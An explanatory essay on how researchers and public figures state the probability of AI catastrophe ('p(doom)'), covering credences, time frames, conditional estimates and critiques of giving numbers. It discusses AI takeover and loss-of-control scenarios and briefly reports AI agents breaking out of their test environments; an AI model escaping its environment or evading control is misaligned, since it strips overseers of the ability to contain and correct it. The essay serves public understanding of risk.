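# Stating Optimism or Pessimism about AI Risk: A General Level of Confidence or a Number?

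## What does a statement of optimism or pessimism about AI say?

People who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence are often asked how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Some answer with a percentage, while others say only that they are cautiously optimistic or that the risk is meaningful. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the two main ways a catastrophe could happen are that people turn very powerful AI into a weapon or that they lose control of it. Much of the worry is about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would outdo humans at practically every kind of thinking.

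The percentage is nicknamed p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term comes from LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk, where a programmer named Tim Tyler used it in a comment in 2009. In 2010 he argued that organisations which raise money to prevent doom have an interest in a high p(doom). The next known use is from 2021, when the AI researcher Rohin Shah used the phrase in a published discussion, and nobody seems to know whether he got it from Tyler. People often credit the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, but he dislikes it. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces an exchange in which another forum member traces the habit of giving a p(doom) to his 2022 essay "Death with Dignity", and Yudkowsky replies that the essay never gave an absolute number. The term came into general use after OpenAI released ChatGPT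 in late 2022. A year later, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) explained the phrase to readers as new tech slang. In September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned with a public warning, and according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely exchange such figures.

### Belief by degrees

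The "p" stands for a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Titelbaum uses "credence", "degree of belief" and "degree of confidence" for the same attitude in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain.

Someone who gives a 10% probability of human extinction is stating a credence, which is how confident they are that it will happen. Many people accept probabilities for rain but object to them for extinction, because rainy days recur and can be counted, while humanity has never gone extinct. This objection assumes that a probability must be a frequency. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* compares a credence to a spectator's judgment of a match between two teams that have never met. The spectator can still think that team A has a 20% chance of winning, and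 show it by accepting odds of 4 to 1 against that team.

The link with betting also constrains which credences are reasonable. *Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a person with credence *p* in a claim as willing to pay up to *p* dollars for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true. Suppose a spectator has a credence of 0.6 that team A wins and also 0.6 that it doesn't. He pays 60 cents for each ticket, $1.20 in all, and exactly one of them pays out $1, so he loses 20 cents whatever the result. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the guaranteed loss is a standard argument that credences in a claim and in its denial should add up to 1, even when the event happens only once.

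Bets are an imperfect measure of credence, because people bet erratically and nobody could collect on human extinction. A person's credences can also be coherent and still badly wrong. A single event will never show that 10% was the right figure for it, but others can check the person's calibration, that is, whether the things to which they give 10% happen about one time in ten. Credences also differ in firmness. AISafety.info notes that people's figures for AI catastrophe may drift with whatever is on their minds, without any new information. Philosophers call a credence resilient if new evidence would barely move it. Some philosophers think a vague belief should be represented by a set of probabilities, called an imprecise credence.

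### The forms an answer takes

A point estimate is a single figure, such as 10%. A bound gives only a lower or an upper limit. "More than 10%" is true of someone at 11% and of someone at 95%, so it rules out only low estimates. A range gives both limits, but it doesn't show why the speaker gave a range instead of a single figure. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. He might be wavering between two numbers, or he might think the answer depends on what companies and governments do next. Some people make comparisons instead of giving figures. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and sceptic of these fears, said that doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust, but a listener needs an estimate of the odds of nuclear holocaust to interpret that.

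People can also express optimism or pessimism in words. A verbal probability, such as "unlikely" or "a real chance", attaches a rough likelihood to an event, while a general attitude, such as "I'm optimistic about AI", need not refer to an event. According to AISafety.info, one person may use "optimistic" for a p(doom) below 1% and another for anything below 20%. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, an interviewer asked for her p(doom), and she answered that she was an optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, she said no, it was more like 15%.

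### Of what, by when, and if what?

Khan's 15% chance of doom is clearer than "optimist", but "doom" is ambiguous. Some people use it to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control to machines. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it would affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave room for recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. The existential category goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which covers both extinction and the destruction of the potential of intelligent life originating on Earth. These categories don't match most people's sense of how bad an outcome is. A war that killed a billion people would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt, while a comfortable future in which AI systems permanently held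 all the power could be. Someone who expects AI to kill all but a few thousand people can also truthfully put the probability of extinction near zero.

In the spring of 2023, headlines gave different probabilities for Paul Christiano's view of AI risk because they referred to different outcomes. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, reported that figure for an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. Other headlines that week said that Christiano, who once led safety research at OpenAI, put the chance of "doom" at 50%. He hadn't changed his mind between interviews. Days earlier, he had published separate credences of 46% that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, 22% for an AI takeover, and 15% for a takeover by systems that humans themselves had built.

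The misunderstanding can do more damage in conversation, where nobody prints a correction. A reader of Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), an essay against the term, gave a hypothetical example. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that humans will probably lose power to AI. Bob asks why AI would kill everyone, and says his is 5%. He also thinks a loss of power is 95% likely, but considers it an acceptable tradeoff. Alice leaves believing that he puts the chance of losing power at 5%. They seem to disagree about how likely that loss is, and miss their real disagreement about whether it is acceptable.

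Differing time frames cause the same problem. King lists time frames ranging from the next five or ten years to the next two centuries, and mentions a podcaster who apparently means "ever". Extending the period can't lower the probability, so someone who says 10% for the coming decade is more alarmed than someone who says 10% for the century, even though they give the same number.

The condition is the part that people most often leave out. A figure may assume that someone builds superintelligence, or that someone builds it soon with present techniques, or it may assume nothing and average over everything the speaker thinks could happen. The arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. Suppose a woman gives 60% to superintelligence arriving this century, 30% to a catastrophe if it does, and no chance at all to an AI catastrophe otherwise. Her overall credence is

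0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18.

A forecaster can hold one set of beliefs about AI risk and honestly give several different figures. She might put the chance of catastrophe at 30% if superintelligence is built, and the chance of catastrophe from AI this century at 18%. If she also gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and expects any catastrophe to follow quickly, her figure for the decade is 6%. A reporter who printed the 30% figure as her forecast for the century would overstate it by two thirds.

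A man who gives superintelligence only a 20% chance of arriving this century, but a 90% chance of going wrong if it does, also has a p(doom) of 18%. He and the woman share that number but agree about very little. If AI progress sped up so much that superintelligence looked certain, her figure would rise to 30% and his to 90%. One of Yudkowsky's complaints about p(doom) is that people with the same number "may have wildly different models".

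His first complaint is that a useful figure would depend on what people do. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if companies race to superintelligence and 5% if they go slowly, and is 90% sure they will go slowly. Her overall figure is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50%, or 9.5%. She will report "about 10%" and may well call herself an optimist, even though she thinks a race would have a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. A company that quoted her 10% as a reason to race would be misreading her, because her figure is low only because she expects companies not to race.

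### Three things called optimism

So far "optimistic" has meant a forecast that things will probably go well. People also use the word for a temperament, the habit of looking on the bright side, and for a resolve to make things go well, which the speaker would like others to share.

One self-described pessimist on LessWrong uses a football analogy to distinguish expecting to succeed from being determined to try. The captain of a high school team in an exhibition game against top professionals can and should play to win, and should look for strange tactics that might work, but would be foolish to expect to win. In the same way, the commenter works as hard as he can to prevent an AI catastrophe while thinking that it will probably happen. He objects to people who treat his pessimism as a character flaw, because he reached it by looking at problems that seem to him fatal and unsolved.

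The opposite mistake is probably just as common. A laboratory head who says she is optimistic about solving the safety problem may be making a promise to her staff, while an investor in the audience may take it as an estimate of the odds. Khan's answer can be read either way. At 15%, she thought things would more likely than not turn out fine, so "optimist" was accurate as a forecast, but she may also have been describing her attitude to public life.

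Temperament can also affect the forecast, even when it is stated as a number. Suppose a man is so gloomy by nature that he starts out at odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct, then learns of a promising safety technique and drops to 9 to 1. Asked for his credence, he says 90%, which mostly reflects his disposition. But his odds fell by a factor of eleven, so he has found what he considers strong evidence for survival, and nobody will hear about it unless they ask what changed his mind.

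### One's own view and the view after listening to others

A sincere forecast can still be either of two things. The independent view is what a person concludes from the arguments alone. The adjusted view is where the same person ends up after giving weight to the fact that other informed people disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, has given both. His independent impression put the danger above 50%. His view with everything considered was 10% to 20%, which is the figure that Axios prints for him, along with his remark that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. (Some people call the adjusted view an "outside view", but that phrase also covers reasoning from comparable cases in history, which a person can do without consulting anybody.)

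Hinton's independent and adjusted figures are equally honest, but they suit different purposes. Suppose two people guess the number of beans in a jar. The first writes down 1,000. The second thinks 5,000, but sees the first guess, decides that she is probably too high and writes 3,000. That is sensible if she only wants to be close. But the average of the written guesses is 2,000, while the average of what the two people thought on their own is 3,000. The first person's guess has received three quarters of the weight. Similarly, when experts move their figures towards one another before a survey, the results give too much weight to whoever spoke first and show more agreement than the experts' separate judgements would support. Someone pooling opinions about AI should therefore ask for independent views, while someone who wants to know what Hinton would bet on should ask for his adjusted figure.

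## How do researchers and public figures state their overall view today?

Many of the statements in circulation at the end of 2026 come from one week in September, or react to it.

### The September 2026 episode

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, wrote on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". In the same thread, parts of which appear in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that those building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", though he hears the same people express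 fear.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), replied that Coxon was correct about what the staff believe. He also gave his own estimate of the chance that AI will kill all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, then said the fear was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. On Wednesday Geoffrey Hinton discussed the danger on the BBC, and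 Paul Christiano published a warning as he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. By Thursday Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, and a senior Pentagon official had dismissed the whole episode as a "doom loop".

These replies are decent evidence that the fear is sincere and not confined to one disgruntled employee. They can't show how many people share it, because those who agreed had more reason to post than those who didn't. They also support Coxon's charge about belief better than his charge about softened phrasing. Hubinger, Wang and Turner confirmed that researchers are afraid, but their posts don't address whether executives play down that fear to reporters.

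Coxon gave no probability in that post, and "could kill us all" is consistent with either 2% or 60%. His date also differs from Hubinger's, although Hubinger wrote as if he were simply agreeing. The end of the decade is 2030, while "within the next decade" runs to 2036, and six years is a long time at the pace they expect.

The difference matters for reading sceptics' replies. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026) told the CNN presenter who had interviewed Coxon that he needn't worry about extinction by 2030. Marcus is a longstanding critic of the AI companies, and his denial is flat, but it only covers the years to 2030. He also thinks that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually. A reader could consistently accept both Marcus's view of 2030 and Hubinger's view of 2036.

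### Bounds and single figures

Hubinger's answer is easier to use than most because he named both the outcome and the period, but he gave only a lower limit for the probability. Listeners tend to assume he meant something like "a bit over 10%", since a person who thought extinction more likely than not would normally say so. That inference is reasonable, but Hubinger didn't commit himself to it. Axios treated his lower limit as his estimate when it compared the warning to a head of safety at Boeing announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft.

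He also didn't say in that sentence what the danger depends on. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which relays the BBC's reporting, he called the risk from existing models "low" and said he was worried about AI that might soon develop and improve itself. A reader who saw only the ">10%" could easily have thought he meant today's chatbots.

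Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also gave a bound. In a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, he put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at no less than 10% and called that "ridiculously high". The Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, gives no time period for the estimate. The phrase "ridiculously high" adds Nanda's view of how much risk is tolerable, which is useful because another person might find 10% reassuring.

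Turner moved from words to a number within about six weeks. At a summit on 23 October, he put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, as EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports from the recording. Readers of his September post could not have told whether he meant one in three or one in twenty. He added, "It depends on what we do next," so one in three could be his average over everything people might do or his forecast if they carry on as they are. In the second case, the figure could be much lower after the slowdown of the largest training runs that he was urging.

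Hinton was more hedged on the BBC, saying that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Strictly, this means only that a sensible person could answer 10%. Such a person could also answer 5% or 30%, and Hinton's own answer might differ. *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026) gives Hinton's own estimate as 10% to 20% over three decades. If he had Hubinger's ten years in mind on the BBC, and the risk stayed the same from one decade to the next, the risk over thirty years would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, which is above that range. Perhaps he had a longer period in mind, thinks the risk will be concentrated in the first decade, or has become more worried.

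He told CNN that such figures are only a "gut feeling", so it is doubtful that this arithmetic deserves much weight. A listener can conclude that he wouldn't defend 10% against 15%. It is harder to tell how much further off the feeling might be, but his independent impression of more than 50% suggests a large margin of error.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a number for a vaguely described outcome. He told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A listener can infer that he thinks it three times as likely that things won't go that badly, but the phrase could cover extinction, a permanent dictatorship, or a terrible war that people survive. Reporters have interpreted it differently. Axios elsewhere wrote of a "catastrophic outcome", while Royle took him to be talking about "our existence". His credence in extinction could be 5%, if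 extinction accounts for a fifth of the 25%, or close to 25%, if it accounts for nearly all of it.

### "Meaningful risk", and the figures behind it

The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. Christiano (2026) wrote in *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* that he now saw "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Semafor quoted those words, and Axios quoted his remark that if people lost control of a superintelligence, most of them could die. Neither report included a percentage, so readers learned that he considered the risk big enough to worry about but not how likely he thought it was.

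He did give figures of 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three in a note at the end of the statement. He said they were meant to convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and that he had no model that produces precise or stable estimates.

Even with that disclaimer, the two figures are more informative than "meaningful". A steady risk of 4% a year would come to 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, over three years, but he gave 15%, so he expects the danger to grow. If the first year passes safely, his figures imply a risk of roughly 6% in each of the next two. They also show how long a period he means by "very near term", a phrase another speaker might use for twenty years.

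The comparison with 2023 is less straightforward. His 22% for an AI takeover then had no calendar date, while the new 15% covers only the next three years, and his figure for all time would have to be at least as high. He also wrote that he believed the new estimate "now" because of recent progress, which suggests that he hadn't become more hopeful. The outcomes aren't quite identical, though, and in 2023 he warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure.

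His new position as a director may have affected the wording of the main text. Some commenters on LessWrong thought he had softened it for that reason, while another found the statement stark by his earlier standards. Both could be right if he had become more cautious in his wording but his fears had grown even more.

The figures discussed so far look comparable until the outcomes and periods stand next to them.

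| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade |
| Neel Nanda | at least 10% | human extinction | none reported |
| Alex Turner | one in three | AI kills humanity | ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | human extinction | three decades |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none reported |
| Paul Christiano (2026) | 4% and 15% | catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | one year and three years |

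Only Hubinger and Turner gave figures for the same outcome over the same period, and they may not disagree, because Turner's one in three is consistent with Hubinger's more than 10%. Christiano's 4% is the smallest number in the table, but it is a risk per year. If it stayed the same for ten years, it would add up to about one in three, the same as Turner's figure, although Christiano's is for losing control and Turner's is for everyone dying. Christiano didn't make a ten-year forecast, and the risk might well fall once people learn how to control such systems. Even so, it would be misleading to rank these six people by the size of their numbers, because that would put Christiano at the bottom.

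### Declining to give a number

A few hours after Hubinger's reply, Jason Wolfe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, answered it with "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction". He added that AI could go badly for humanity in a number of ways, and that at the current pace humanity would be "quite lucky" to find and stay on the narrow path between them. Since people don't usually call an outcome lucky if they expect it, a listener can infer that Wolfe thinks some kind of bad outcome is more likely than not at the current pace. That is a stronger claim than Amodei's 25%, if the two mean similar things by "badly". Wolfe didn't say in what share of those bad outcomes everyone dies.

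Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, conveyed much less about the odds. In the Palisade videos he said it was "anybody's guess" whether AI would lead to a cure for cancer, the loss of every job or perhaps everyone's death. He almost certainly didn't mean that each outcome had a one-in-three chance, though his words could be taken that way literally. He did say clearly that companies should be taking very careful steps and were racing instead, a view consistent with any probability of extinction above a fairly low threshold.

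In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, written in October, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) is also open about not knowing how worried he ought to be. He says this is partly why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety. He calls himself "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position. He uses a number only when he writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

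That calculation depends only on the size of the reduction, so the result is the same whether the risk falls from 30% to 29.9% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. Gowers can therefore believe the work is worth doing without having a settled view of the total risk. Drake Thomas of Anthropic made a similar statement during the September episode, when he said he would burn all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Listeners learn from this what he would give up, but not how likely he thinks survival is.

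### "Non-zero"

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected more firmly to numbers in early 2024. Asked for his p(doom) on the podcast Hard Fork, he said that putting a probability on it was nonsense. He took the disagreement between Hinton and Yann LeCun as a sign that nobody knows, and said that the risk was non-zero and worth researching carefully. Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief AI readiness officer, similarly told Fortune in August 2026 that the risk is "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing.

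"Non-zero" excludes only a credence of exactly 0. It describes both someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion and Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher whose estimate Axios gives as 99.99%. In its coverage of Hubinger's post, Axios wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade, though Hubinger's actual claim was more than 10%. Some listeners will hear the phrase as a polite way of saying "tiny" and others as an alarming admission, and the speaker has said nothing to correct either group.

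A person's other statements and actions are often more informative than the phrase. Ibrahim signed the 2023 statement that likened the urgency of preventing extinction from AI to that of preventing nuclear war, and she told Royle that it would be irresponsible not to discuss existential risk. Someone who thought the chance was one in a billion would be unlikely to do either. This suggests her credence is well above that, but not whether it is 1% or 20%.

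### Sceptics and optimists

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is the best-known researcher on the other side. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline's "zero concerns" actually refers to recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, which he blames on bad design and calls "totally preventable". Neither remark gives a probability, and having no concerns about a risk doesn't mean assigning it a probability of zero.

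He also called Amodei "deluded", so we can safely infer that his own credence is far below Amodei's 25%. How far below matters in practice. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths, the same number that Gowers thought worth a mathematician's career, while a one-in-a-billion chance means eight. Someone with either estimate could truthfully say they weren't worried at all, but the person with the higher estimate would struggle to explain why nobody should work on the problem.

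Giving a very small number is a strong commitment. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.01% is claiming odds of 9,999 to 1 against it, and is as confident that it won't happen as Yampolskiy is that it will. LeCun's comparison with nuclear holocaust avoids that commitment, and he has said that any guess about the risk is a wild one.

The psychologist Steven Pinker is another sceptic who argues mostly in words. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published in late November, Pinker (2026) recalls the scepticism about such scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* and takes issue with the blogger Scott Alexander. He reports that Alexander puts the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. The two fractions come from separate essays, so they may be answers Alexander gave on different occasions rather than a range he holds. Pinker remarks that the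 range makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio's winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The comparison gives readers a feel for the size of Alexander's claim and shows that Pinker finds it absurd, but they can't tell from it whether Pinker would say one in a hundred or one in a million.

People who sound optimistic about AI don't always give a low probability of disaster. Elon Musk has told The Economist that goods will be so cheap by 2036 that money won't matter, and Royle describes him as consistently painting a utopian picture. Yet Musk has also put the risk from AI as high as 20%. He can hold both views if he thinks abundance is the likely result and catastrophe the main alternative, but few people who had heard only his prediction about money would guess that he puts the risk that high.

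## What is wrong with giving a number?

Within a week of Hubinger's post, Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, asked people who work at AI companies to stop giving figures like Hubinger's in public. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) had already argued against such figures in more detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, but they ask for less than Gold does. They want governments not to rely on the figures, and they say explicitly that they aren't asking forecasters to stop publishing them. Someone could agree that no law should be based on Hubinger's 10% and still want to know that he believes it.

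### No sound method

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of a crash by counting crashes among similar drivers, a group called a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor say that extinction from AI has no useful reference class. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as candidates, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or to lose control of it.

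Even plentiful data may not produce a reliable estimate, as *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* illustrates with terrorism. Researchers compiled more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years and found that the death tolls follow a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by about the same factor. Extending this pattern to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next fifty years. But the data cover only about three orders of magnitude and the extension covers seven more, so a very slight change in the pattern could make the answer a thousand times smaller. A similar count of deaths from AI would have far fewer cases, all of them involving systems much weaker than the ones people fear.

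When forecasters lack data, they can sometimes calculate from a theory. Scientists have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how quickly impacts become rarer as they get bigger. They can also use data from nuclear tests to help work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has an accepted theory of this kind for AI risk, which depends on future inventions and on how governments respond to them.

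That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people trained in forecasting, with good records on questions such as geopolitics) tried to persuade one another. The experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds.

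Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we can't use track records to decide whom to trust. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and is scored with a standard logarithmic rule. The rival's floor affects only one question in a hundred and lowers her score on those questions by roughly a hundredth of a point, so the average gap is around one ten-thousandth of a point. Luck affects the scores far more than that, so it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the perfect forecaster is better.

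Their conclusion that nobody could ever detect such a habit of overrating rare events depends heavily on their set-up. A tester who suspected the habit would ask only about rare events. Suppose the rival said 1% about 300 unrelated events that each had a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly none would happen, whereas if 1% were accurate, at least one would happen about 95% of the time. So a few hundred well-chosen questions could expose a large exaggeration. But the tester would learn nothing directly about AI, and skill at forecasting coups or epidemics may not carry over to it.

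Scott Alexander, whose figures Pinker attacked, denies that a probability has to come from a formal method. He points out in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that people give 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin they suspect is biased, without knowing which way. They know much more about the fair coin, but the figure only describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind it can ask.

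Alexander also describes a team of forecasters called Samotsvety, who might tell a client that a president has a 17% chance of being impeached. No formula produces the 17%. But events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader would do better using their numbers than numbers picked at random. This is good evidence that informal judgement can produce useful probabilities, but weaker evidence that it does so for AI, and Alexander grants that people are less confident in their AI figures than in their figures for politics.

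Alexander is less convincing when he says that somebody with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50%. Such a person could just as well divide the future into three cases, in which AI kills everyone, most people or nobody, and by the same reasoning give extinction one chance in three. He adds that nobody is so ignorant, since we all know that most technologies don't destroy the world. But people do sometimes treat a middling figure as the modest answer. *Eight reasons* describes Ed, who knows little about supervolcanoes. He thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a huge eruption in the next fifty years, so he puts the chance at 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower. A 10% for AI could arise the same way, and the only way to find out is to ask for the reasons behind it.

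A staff member at the forecasting site Metaculus offered another defence of numbers, that people can compare and revise them. In the staff member's example, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. The sceptic sees a 1% chance that AI will help someone shut down the US power grid for a day, and the worried person sees an 80% chance. If such an attack happened, the sceptic would raise the risk to one in a thousand, while the worried person would raise it only to 10.2%.

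The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe after it, is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the total risk the sceptic started with. The error is a reason to give numbers, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only said "I'm not worried, but a big cyberattack would make me think again."

The lack of a method is a strong reason not to treat anyone's 10% as a measurement, or to read much into the difference between 10% and 15%. But stating a general attitude doesn't solve the problem, because "I am optimistic" has no reference class either. Narayanan and Kapoor's own outlook relies on a comparison with the past. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents AI as a "normal" technology like electricity and the internet, and rejects the picture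 of it as something like a separate species. That comparison may well be right, but it is the very point pessimists dispute.

They also use a number to explain what they mean by optimism. They say Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist, which puts their limit at around 0.015%, or one in 7,000. They don't claim to have a method for choosing this limit, but it makes their use of the word much clearer.

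### Acting on a figure and saying it

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest on government. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, if officials want to restrict the open release of AI models, they owe the companies and researchers who would lose out a better reason than a forecaster's hunch.

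The uncertainty also matters greatly in practice. A 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. Someone might favour halting AI development at the higher figure but only a modest research budget at the lower one. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament were at least that far apart.

A government that ignores numerical estimates of AI risk still has to decide what to do, and it can't do that without some view of the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they advise against restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase existential risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident about what would increase it, and that a sensible policy should also do well if the risk is high.

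Their partial answer is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That is a reasonable rule for many laws, but it doesn't show that the risk is low, and it applies just as much to an official who justifies a restriction by saying she is deeply pessimistic. She would probably be harder to hold to account than one who said 10%, since her critics couldn't ask whether she would support the same restriction at 1%.

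These objections don't give researchers a reason to withhold their figures. A minister who hears that the head of alignment research at a leading company puts the chance of extinction above 10% learns something about what that person believes. She can then ask for the arguments, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor want. They think forecasters should publish their reasoning and evidence with their numbers, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so.

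### False authority

Gold objects that when Anthropic's head of alignment science says "10%", journalists and other non-technical people assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and tested biological mechanisms, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold adds that neither Hubinger, who left college in 2019, nor Coxon has ten years of professional experience. He accepts that putting probabilities on beliefs can help people compare and update them, but he thinks that in public they should describe the dangers without making up a number.

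Youth can't be the main problem, because Geoffrey Hinton has worked on neural networks for decades and his estimate is similar. Gold's stronger argument is that technical knowledge of AI doesn't include knowledge of how governments, infrastructure and other complex systems fail, which applies to Hinton too.

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that averaging such hunches only turns many baseless numbers into one. She argues that when a famous researcher gives a number, only the researcher's reputation supports it. She is right, but reputation also supports statements without numbers. When LeCun says he isn't worried at all, people listen because he is a celebrated scientist. Coxon's post drew well over 100 million views without giving a probability. Axios reports that its warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger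 backed it, but Hubinger is a senior figure who also gave a number, so we can't tell how much the number contributed.

A number, unlike a general attitude, suggests that somebody worked it out. Valentine (2026) makes this point in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, writing from inside the LessWrong community, where people give such figures freely. Most probabilities that ordinary people encounter, such as the chance of rain or the odds of surviving surgery, come from an established procedure. If a financial adviser told you that your portfolio had a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admitted that he had guessed, you would be angry, even if he had sincerely believed it. Using a round figure like 10% doesn't necessarily make it sound more like a guess, because weather forecasters use round figures too.

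The obvious remedy is to label the figure as a personal credence, a statement only of what the speaker believes. Alexander compares "Yoshua Bengio's p(doom) is 20%" to "climatologists believe global warming is real", since both report what knowledgeable people think, and listeners who want the reasons can read them elsewhere. The comparison makes the AI figure seem better supported than it is, because climatologists largely agree with one another and have a great deal of data. But he is right that neither sentence is presented as the evidence itself.

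Labelling a number as a guess or an opinion doesn't work very well in practice. Hubinger introduced his 10% estimate with "I personally think", and Shendruk quoted those words but still found that the number sounded scientific. One Axios article printed Hinton's 10% to 20% with his remark that anyone who estimates such things is making a wild guess, but Axios's September report gave the range without the remark. Valentine suggests giving a figure only after saying that there are no good models and that researchers disagree about basic assumptions, but admits that people who quote the figure usually leave out these caveats.

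The alternatives that Valentine considers also have costs:

| What the speaker says | What it costs |
|---|---|
| "a small but serious chance" | the listener no longer gets the estimate |
| the median from a survey of researchers | it isn't the speaker's own view |
| no figure, but the risk is "way too high" | the listener learns hardly anything about the odds |

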